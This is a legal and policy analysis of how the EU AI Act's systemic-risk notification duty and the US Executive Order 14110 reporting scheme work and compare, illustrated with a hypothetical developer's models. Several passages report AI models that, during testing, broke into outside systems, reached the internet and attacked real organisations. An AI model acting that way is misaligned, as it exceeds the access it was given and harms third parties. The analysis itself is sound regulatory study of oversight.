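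The early deadline means that Saltmarsh has to predict on day 14 how capable Curlew will be, when the model has had less than a fifth of its training. It could do this by extrapolating from smaller models, for example. It also has to tell a regulator that its next product will be unimpressive, which may conflict with what it tells investors. Article 52 does not expressly let a provider submit its arguments after the notice, and the reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) is for models that the Commission has designated. If Saltmarsh sent a notice without arguments and Curlew then proved less capable than expected, it could presumably write to the AI Office, but no paragraph would entitle it to a new decision. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties.

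### Models that stay inside the company

Lawyers disagree about whether Saltmarsh would owe the Commission a notice if it decided never to release Curlew and gave it only to its own staff. Pistillo (2025) calls the question open in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary revised in May 2026.

The question matters in practice because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. A model can also do damage before release. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after similar disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. Soares (2026) reports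 in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts are now questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

The case against a pre-release duty begins with the Act's definitions, which exclude models still in research or prototyping and count a company as a provider only if it places a model on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Zhang Ying reaches a similar conclusion in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), and treats it as a structural loophole that arose because lawmakers had finished models in mind.

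Applied fully, this reading would defeat Article 52(1), because every model is in development before its release. A duty to notify before training ends can only work if it binds companies that have not yet placed the model on the market. The legal database Lexis+ describes the same tension, noting that the Act appears not to cover the development phase, although the Commission has acknowledged that some duties, including notification, relate to it.

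The Commission seems to resolve the tension by looking at what the company intends. In its guidelines, it expected the first notices from companies training models "with a view to placing" them on the market, and its *General FAQ* refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". That is sensible, but it leaves a gap for a company that changes its plans. If Saltmarsh trained Curlew for internal use and decided on day 200 to release it on day 205, its duty would arguably begin with the decision, and the two-week deadline would fall on day 214, after the release. Neither the Act nor the guidelines address this case.

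The argument for covering internal models relies mainly on *Recital 97*. When a company builds its own model into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The law firm guide Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and illustrates it with a system that a company sells. Pistillo takes it further, in three steps:

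1. Companies that use AI heavily in-house generally use general-purpose models.
2. To make such a model useful, they connect it to data, tools and permissions, which turns it into an AI system.
3. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union, so the model inside that system is on the market even if no customer ever sees it.

On this argument, the Act covers a coding assistant that uses a model's weights, but not the bare weights on a server. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover in-house systems with weak, narrow models and leave out those with the most capable ones. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

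There are two good replies. First, Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, a rule Pistillo himself relies on against a different recital. Second, Recital 97 goes on to exempt a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

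In its guidelines, the Commission infers the converse of that exemption. Internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the company needs that use to supply its customers, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. Assuming that Saltmarsh has staff and customers in the EU, the answers for Curlew are roughly as follows.

| What Saltmarsh does with Curlew | Does it owe a notice? |
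|---|---|
| Runs it inside an app that it sells in the EU | Yes |
| Screens job applicants in Madrid with it | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Summarises its own staff meetings with it | Probably not |
| Develops its next commercial model with it | Unclear |

The last row matters most. A company could say that Curlew only speeds up work its engineers would do anyway, so it isn't essential to any product. That argument gets harder to defend as Curlew does more of the work.

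Saltmarsh might also rely on the research exemption in Article 2(6), which covers models that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo argues the exemption is narrow. A model that also drafts contracts or answers staff questions has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the company puts the result into service or on the market. Using Curlew to build a commercial successor looks more like product-oriented research, although the Act does not define either term.

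On the text alone, the narrow reading seems stronger for a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. But the Commission enforces the Act, and its list of examples already includes some internal uses, so a company with an internal model that supports an EU product would be taking a risk by not filing a notice. Filing takes little work, but companies hesitate because it amounts to accepting the heavier duties of the systemic-risk class for a model they may never sell. California's SB 53 is worded more clearly. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

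The dispute also affects incident reporting. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents.

### Models kept out of the EU

A company that offers a model in the EU has the same duty to notify under the Act wherever it is based. A company that trains a model in California, uses it only there and never supplies it to anyone in the EU probably doesn't have to notify, because the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" both refer to the Union.

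The harder case is a model that reaches the EU through another company. If Saltmarsh supplies Curlew to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a translation service and sells that service in Germany, the Commission considers Curlew to be on the EU market from then on and normally treats Saltmarsh as the provider. Saltmarsh can avoid that role by excluding use and distribution in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The Singaporean company then becomes the provider and takes on the duty to notify. It may not know how much compute Saltmarsh used, and Curlew may already have been on sale elsewhere for a year.

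## What the Commission can do after a notification

A model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the compute threshold, and the Commission does not have to confirm this. If Saltmarsh files a notice for Curlew, its planned model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and claims no exception, the company may never receive a formal decision. The Commission needs to make a decision only if a provider argues that its model is an exception, or if the Commission wants to put a model in the class on its own initiative.

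### Accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments

Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects a provider's arguments if they lack enough evidence and the provider has failed to show that its model presents no systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's general FAQ, if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider, but if it rejects them, the provider has owed those duties since the model met the threshold.

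Suppose Curlew crosses the threshold on day 40 and the Commission answers on day 100. Saltmarsh has to comply during those 60 days whatever the answer is, and anything it neglects in that time is a breach. It can stop complying on day 100 only if the answer is yes.

Saltmarsh could wait a long time for the Commission's answer, because Article 52 sets no deadline and does not treat silence as acceptance. It can still release Curlew on day 130 even if the Commission has not answered, provided it is meeting the duties.

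### Designating a model

The Commission can designate a model over the threshold without having been notified. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which gives the text of that recital, says this power is meant for both models the Commission had not known about and models whose providers failed to notify it. Designation determines the model's status but does not excuse a provider's failure to notify.

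Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It has to consider a list of criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the estimated cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
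- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set minimum scores, and the Commission makes an overall assessment. In an FAQ that covers AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore qualify if it can work alone for days with a web browser and a command line, while a somewhat larger chatbot with few users might not. User counts suit companies that sell access to a model, but are much less useful for models whose weights people can download without registering.

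The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which would be 31, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative and corrective powers. This route was barely available during the first year of the notification duty. At the end of July 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the panel had "recently held its first meeting".

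A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. An argument that the provider overlooked before the designation doesn't count as new. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months to ask again. The provider can also challenge the designation in the EU courts, as with other Commission decisions addressed to a company.

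### The list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty took effect, the Commission does not appear to have published either the list or a count of notifications. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models providers have notified, how many exceptions the Commission has granted, or whether it has designated any models.

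Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received the AI Office's first requests for information in August 2026. That is the closest public number to a count of notifications, but it is a poor substitute because the requests also went to providers of ordinary general-purpose models, and one provider can have several models in the stricter class. Epoch AI's count of 33 models over the threshold in mid-2025 doesn't help much either, because it relies on estimated compute and includes models that were on the market before the duty began.

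The Commission has to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, which is a good reason to leave out unreleased models. If it named Curlew on day 20, competitors would learn about Saltmarsh's next product four months early. This reason is much weaker for a model already on sale, since the list only needs to contain the model's name. Publishing those names would let outside researchers compare the list with their own estimates and point out large models that are missing.

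### The extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
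- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

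The Commission has promised companies that sign the code "increased trust" and says it will focus on whether they follow it, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information.

Signatories to the safety chapter write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general approach to assessing and reducing systemic risk. The model report gives one model's evaluation results and safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

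The code, as published in July 2025, ties both documents to the notice or the release. Suppose Saltmarsh has signed the code, has no framework yet, and sends its notice for Curlew on day 14.

| Document | Deadline | For Curlew |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | Day 42 |
| Copy of the framework for the AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the framework | About day 49 |
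| Model report | By the time of release | Day 130 |
| Full model report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | Up to 15 business days later | About day 151 |

The AI Office has a compute figure for Curlew from day 14 and a description of Saltmarsh's safety procedures by about day 49. But it may not see any of Curlew's test results until day 130, when customers also get the model. If the AI Office thinks Saltmarsh is acting in good faith, the full report can come three weeks after that, although Saltmarsh must send an interim version without delay. So officials learn that a large model is coming well before they learn what it can do. If Saltmarsh publishes the weights, the report may arrive at the same time as the first downloads.

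The code also requires providers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the allocation in the framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This helps enforcement somewhat, because an official with a question about Curlew will know who should have the answer.

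The code sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has five days to send a first report after it learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

### Information requests, evaluations and restrictions

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues, which the Office has held with providers since 2025, as "a first tool of choice". If these dialogues are not enough, the Office can use the formal powers it gained on 2 August 2026.

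| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The information must be necessary |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request that the provider comply with its duties | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
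| 93 | Request that the provider reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its requests. To evaluate a model, it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

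Before requesting access or a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Saltmarsh, for instance, might promise to withhold Curlew's weights until a software maker has fixed the flaws the model can exploit.

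The Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for information, and can evaluate any such model to check compliance. But it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Neither Christoph nor the Future of Life Institute makes that claim. Article 92 isn't expressly limited to released models, but it applies to providers, so the dispute over whether the Act binds a company before release arises here too.

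### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A small laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

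The Commission can impose a fine if a provider, intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignores a request for information or gives a false or incomplete answer
- refuses access for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine.

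The list does not name failure to notify. The Future of Life Institute thinks it "highly plausible" that the "relevant provisions" include Article 52, and that seems right. Otherwise a provider that ignored the duty to notify would risk only designation, the same result as if it had notified honestly.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can do little about those models for now. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI puts over the threshold, in July 2024. If Meta notified the AI Office in 2027, people would already have been downloading the model's weights for three years.

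### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had few staff when the enforcement period began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described a new 38-person enforcement team that the EU presented on 31 July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

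The Commission has also opened a confidential whistleblower tool, which people who work with a provider can use to report possible breaches, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build on a model. An engineer who knew that her employer had hidden a large training run could now tell the AI Office directly, which makes hiding one riskier.

The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent providers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are in the systemic-risk class and to have their documents ready. Providers in that class received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques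 de sécurité*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies asked for information, but the Commission has not published the full list.

In October, the AI Office contacted OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about its disclosure that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. The Commission asked for more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

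The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it lists development as a possible source of systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far.

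None of these reports includes an allegation that a company failed to notify a model, so they are not a test of Article 52. They do show one use for notices. The AI Office had to know which companies provide systemic-risk models before it could send them additional questions, and notices are presumably its main source for that.

According to a Huxiu commentary, OpenAI's team saw unusual communications from a model during testing in May, two months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and let the training continue. A notice would not have covered this, because the AI Act leaves such events to incident reports. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, which somewhat weakens Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of it from a blog post, though both could be true if the blog post came first.

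### The missing waiting period

An obvious criticism of Article 52 is that officials cannot make a company delay a model's release, even if its notice worries them. EU merger law is stricter, since companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The first stage of that review normally takes 25 working days.

A decent answer to the criticism is that the notice is only supposed to start the process. The AI Office learns from it whom to question, and the provider goes on record as owing the Article 55 duties. The Commission can then ask for test results, evaluate the model, and eventually have it taken off the market. Providers therefore have good reason to answer questions before release, and may agree to a delay that the Commission could make binding.

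The strength of that argument depends on how fast the Commission can work. Curlew's notice arrives 116 days before release, but training ends only on day 80, so officials would have at most 50 days with the finished model. In its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission was still assessing written replies 51 days after Euronews reported the inquiry. Those incidents were already over, so the Commission may well move faster when a release is close, but it has yet to show that it can. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order that came a week late would not recall the copies already downloaded.

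Adding a merger-style waiting period to Article 52 would not help much on its own. If the 25 working days started with the notice on day 14, they would run out around day 49, while Curlew was still in training. The wait would not delay Saltmarsh, and officials would have no finished model to examine.

The period would have to start with the model report. Saltmarsh would then have to send the report by about day 95 to release Curlew on day 130. That would leave 15 days after the end of training for all the testing the report describes, so Saltmarsh would probably release Curlew later.

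## Reporting under Executive Order 14110 and how it ended

A provider can meet the AI Act's notification duty with about a page of figures. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report much more, including their plans, security measures and test results. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War to ensure that industry could supply the national defence.

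The order was in force for less than fifteen months, which gave BIS time for one survey and a draft rule.

### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. It also applied to any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster, meaning a group of machines linked closely enough to train a model together.

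To count as a dual-use foundation model under the order, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Examples included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition, and the European Commission takes the same view of the EU's systemic-risk class.

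Developers had to report on:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated physical and cyber threats
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to fix the problems

Cluster owners had a simpler task. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

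These reporting duties applied whether or not the developer released the model. If Saltmarsh had trained a large enough model in California and kept it for its own staff, it would still have had to report. The American scheme therefore avoided the EU's dispute over internal models.

### The interim thresholds

The order also set thresholds in computing operations, which applied until the Commerce Department replaced them with its own.

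| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 Gbit/s |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen if it was trained on genetic sequences. The EU has no equivalent threshold. A model that can only process and generate DNA sequences would probably not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, so its provider would have no duty to notify.

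The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was very high for its time. Reaching it would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the peak speed the Commission uses for that chip. Running at half its peak, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in 23 days. A company with a tenth as many chips could also train a reportable model, but would need almost eight months.

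No model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, used about half as much. The law firm Covington warned in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the duties might not affect most AI systems. Almost a year after the order, BIS wrote in its draft rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS had surveyed the industry by then, so it presumably had a better figure than it published.

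xAI's Grok-3 was well over the order's 10^26 threshold when it came out in early 2025, soon after the order ended, and xAI presumably did much of the training while the order was still in force. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027, which suggests that it would cover far more models today than it did under the order.

### How the survey power works

A president can't impose duties on private companies just by signing an order. The power has to come from the Constitution or from Congress, and Biden's came from section 705 of the DPA, which BIS uses to survey industries that matter to defence. The details are in the survey rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security. In practice, a survey works like this:

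1. Section 705 lets the President obtain information that he thinks necessary or appropriate for administering the DPA, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.
2. Executive Order 13603, which dates from 2012, delegates this power to the Commerce Department, and the department has passed it on to BIS.
3. BIS chooses an industry and settles the purpose and scope of the survey. It may not ask for data that it can already get from a reliable source.
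4. BIS sends the survey, with a deadline, to the companies it has identified.
5. Each company has to answer in full, even if it has promised a customer or supplier to keep the information secret. It can ask for more time, usually up to two weeks, but the original deadline stands until BIS agrees.
6. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it.

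Wilfully refusing to answer is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, and small next to the €15 million or more that the Commission can impose. The prospect of a court order, or of prison for an executive, is probably a much stronger reason to comply.

BIS must keep the answers confidential unless the official in charge of the bureau decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks them faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. This protects trade secrets well, but the public learns very little, so the reporting would not have produced an American version of the EU's list of systemic-risk models.

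BIS can choose to exempt some recipients, including companies with no physical presence in the United States and companies in business for less than a year. The second exemption makes less sense for a new AI laboratory than for a new machine shop, because an AI laboratory can raise enough money to train a very large model in its first year.

The main limit on the power is that it can only be used to collect information. Section 705 allows the government to inspect premises and property and take sworn testimony, as well as send questionnaires, but it gives BIS no authority to stop a training run or delay a release.

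### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Commerce Department until 29 January 2024 to start requiring reports from developers, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS has not published the answers or named the companies, as expected under the confidentiality rules.

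Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that BIS had already assessed the artificial intelligence industry in 1994. Such surveys usually lead to a single long report on the state of an industry.

A single survey did not suit an order that called for reports "on an ongoing basis". If a company planned a huge model in March 2024, its January answers would not cover it. BIS also surveyed only the companies it already knew about. To fix both problems, BIS needed a rule requiring companies to come forward themselves and keep their answers up to date.

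### The draft rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024. A company would have had to e-mail BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring or building a large cluster. BIS proposed raising the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 Gbit/s and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

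The notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. After receiving one, BIS would send questions, and a series of deadlines would follow:

- 30 days to answer the questions
- 14 days to correct a notice or an answer that BIS found incomplete
- 7 days to answer any follow-up questions, unless BIS allowed more time

BIS set no deadline for itself. Its questions had to cover the three topics in the order, plus anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. But the questions "may not be limited to" those topics, so BIS could have asked about almost anything. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

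The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to any person or entity located in the United States. An American laboratory would therefore have had to report a model to BIS even if it sold that model only in Japan. The EU's duties depend instead on where a company offers its model. A French laboratory that trained in France would probably not have had to report to BIS, even if it sold its model to Americans.

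BIS expected the paperwork to take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. This is a very small burden for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

Suppose Saltmarsh decides on 1 May to train a model called Godwit with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training runs from 1 June to 31 August on about 51,000 H100 chips, and Saltmarsh plans to release the model on 1 November. If BIS took about a week to send its questions, the draft rule would have worked as follows.

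| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Saltmarsh decides to train Godwit |
| 1 June | Training begins |
| 15 July | Saltmarsh's first notice is due |
| 25 July | BIS sends its questions |
| 24 August | Saltmarsh's answers are due |
| 31 August | Training ends |
| 15 October | The second notice is due |
| 20 October | BIS sends new questions |
| 1 November | Saltmarsh releases Godwit |
| 19 November | The new answers are due |

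In this example, BIS learns of Godwit when the run is almost half over. The AI Act would have required a notice by 15 May, two months earlier. BIS learns so late because Saltmarsh made its decision just after a quarterly date. If it had decided on 10 April, its notice to BIS would have been due on 15 April, nine days before the resulting EU deadline. A company that plans its runs well ahead would notify BIS between three and six months before training starts.

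The test results are a bigger problem. Saltmarsh can't report on the finished model in August because the model doesn't exist yet, and its next full set of answers isn't due until 18 days after the release. BIS could try to get the results before then by sending a follow-up question in September, which Saltmarsh would have to answer within a week, but such questions were meant only to clarify earlier answers. So even this much broader duty did not guarantee that officials would see the red-team results before the public got the model.

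The draft referred to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a very large weather model would apparently have required a notice, although BIS meant the rule for dual-use foundation models. It was also unclear whether a company should add up several runs on the same model. The Commission's guidelines are much clearer on both points.

### Could a survey power support standing reports?

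Soon after the order came out, prominent Republican officials began to argue that Biden had stretched the DPA too far. They saw the DPA as a law for equipping the military, and BIS wanted to use it to collect safety test results from companies that mostly sell chatbots and coding tools. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI and thinks the draft rule was lawful, gives a fair account of the objections.

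Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the DPA is an emergency statute and should not be used in normal times for purposes that aren't directly related to defence production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when he signed an extension of the DPA in 1992, complaining that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. But Bush seems to have been objecting to what the section allowed, which if anything supports Bullock's reading of the law.

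Section 705 of the DPA doesn't mention an emergency. A bill before Congress would limit a different part of the DPA, the power to prioritize government contracts, to declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this limit as an additional condition, which would be strange if the whole DPA already applied only in emergencies.

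The link to defence is harder to judge. The Act's definition of "national defense" is broad and includes homeland security, energy production and space. BIS also offered a defence reason for each kind of information it wanted:

- Manufacturers are putting AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know which companies can supply suitable models and whether to encourage more of them.
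- A model that fails unpredictably could get soldiers killed, so the government needs to know how developers train and test it.
- An enemy could sabotage a poorly protected model, so the government needs to know about its security.
- Enemies and terrorists could use the models themselves, so the government needs to know about any dangerous capabilities in order to prepare.

The first reason fits what BIS surveys have always been for. The last fits less well, because whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with what American factories can produce. BIS argued that the answer would show whether the country needed to invest in countermeasures. That argument is reasonable given how broadly the Act defines national defence, but it could justify questions about almost any dangerous technology.

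Critics could also point to BIS's own regulations, which define a survey as a request for information that supports an industry assessment and a corresponding study. Indefinite reporting with no final study doesn't fit that definition very well. But BIS can amend its regulations, and was proposing to do so. The statute matters more, and it allows the President to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as he thinks appropriate. Keeping records is an ongoing activity, so Congress doesn't seem to have had only one-off questionnaires in mind. As Bullock says, nothing in the Act forbids a continuous survey.

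His examples from the past are less convincing. Presidents have used the DPA to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American semiconductor firms. These cases show that both parties have read the Act broadly. But neither case was a survey, and the Congressional Research Service says the review of foreign investments is generally considered separate from the rest of the DPA.

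BIS probably had the better legal argument for the basic duty to notify and for questions about security and reliability. Its argument would have been weaker if it had used the open-ended clause to ask about something with no plausible link to defence, such as the political slant of a model's answers. OpenAI seems to have worried about this. It asked BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

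The dispute does not appear to have reached a court. Bullock thought a lawsuit would probably have to come from a company that was required to report, and none of them seemed interested. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and requested more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data, but it did not object to compulsory reporting. The leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so they had little reason to oppose the requirement.

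Even if the rule was legal, there is a good policy objection to it. Members of Congress who voted to renew the DPA were not voting on whether to regulate AI, and a president who can base a new regulatory scheme on an old defence law doesn't need their approval. Bullock accepts that critics can reasonably call this bad policy, and would have preferred Congress to pass a law explicitly authorising the reports.

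### Revocation

The comment period on the draft rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Bullock wrote in October that BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS had published its draft 131 days earlier and had not issued a final version.

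BIS never finalized its proposed rule, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report under it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705. In theory, BIS could have finished the rule on its own initiative, since its power to survey industry came from the DPA and the earlier delegation.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, made that very unlikely. It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's dominance in AI, and required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order did not name the BIS draft, but a reporting rule written to carry out Biden's order was an obvious candidate. BIS does not appear to have taken the rule any further.

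### Could the government use the power again?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) was still in force in early December 2026, but might not be for much longer. Like many parts of the DPA, it expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records that the Act lapsed from October to November 2025, and that the annual defence law then extended it from January to September 2026. A stopgap spending bill moved the expiry date again, from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

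Another extension seems likely, since Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would renew it until September 2031. A House committee approved that bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would also define national defence with more emphasis on public health, which might make it easier to justify questions about biological risks.

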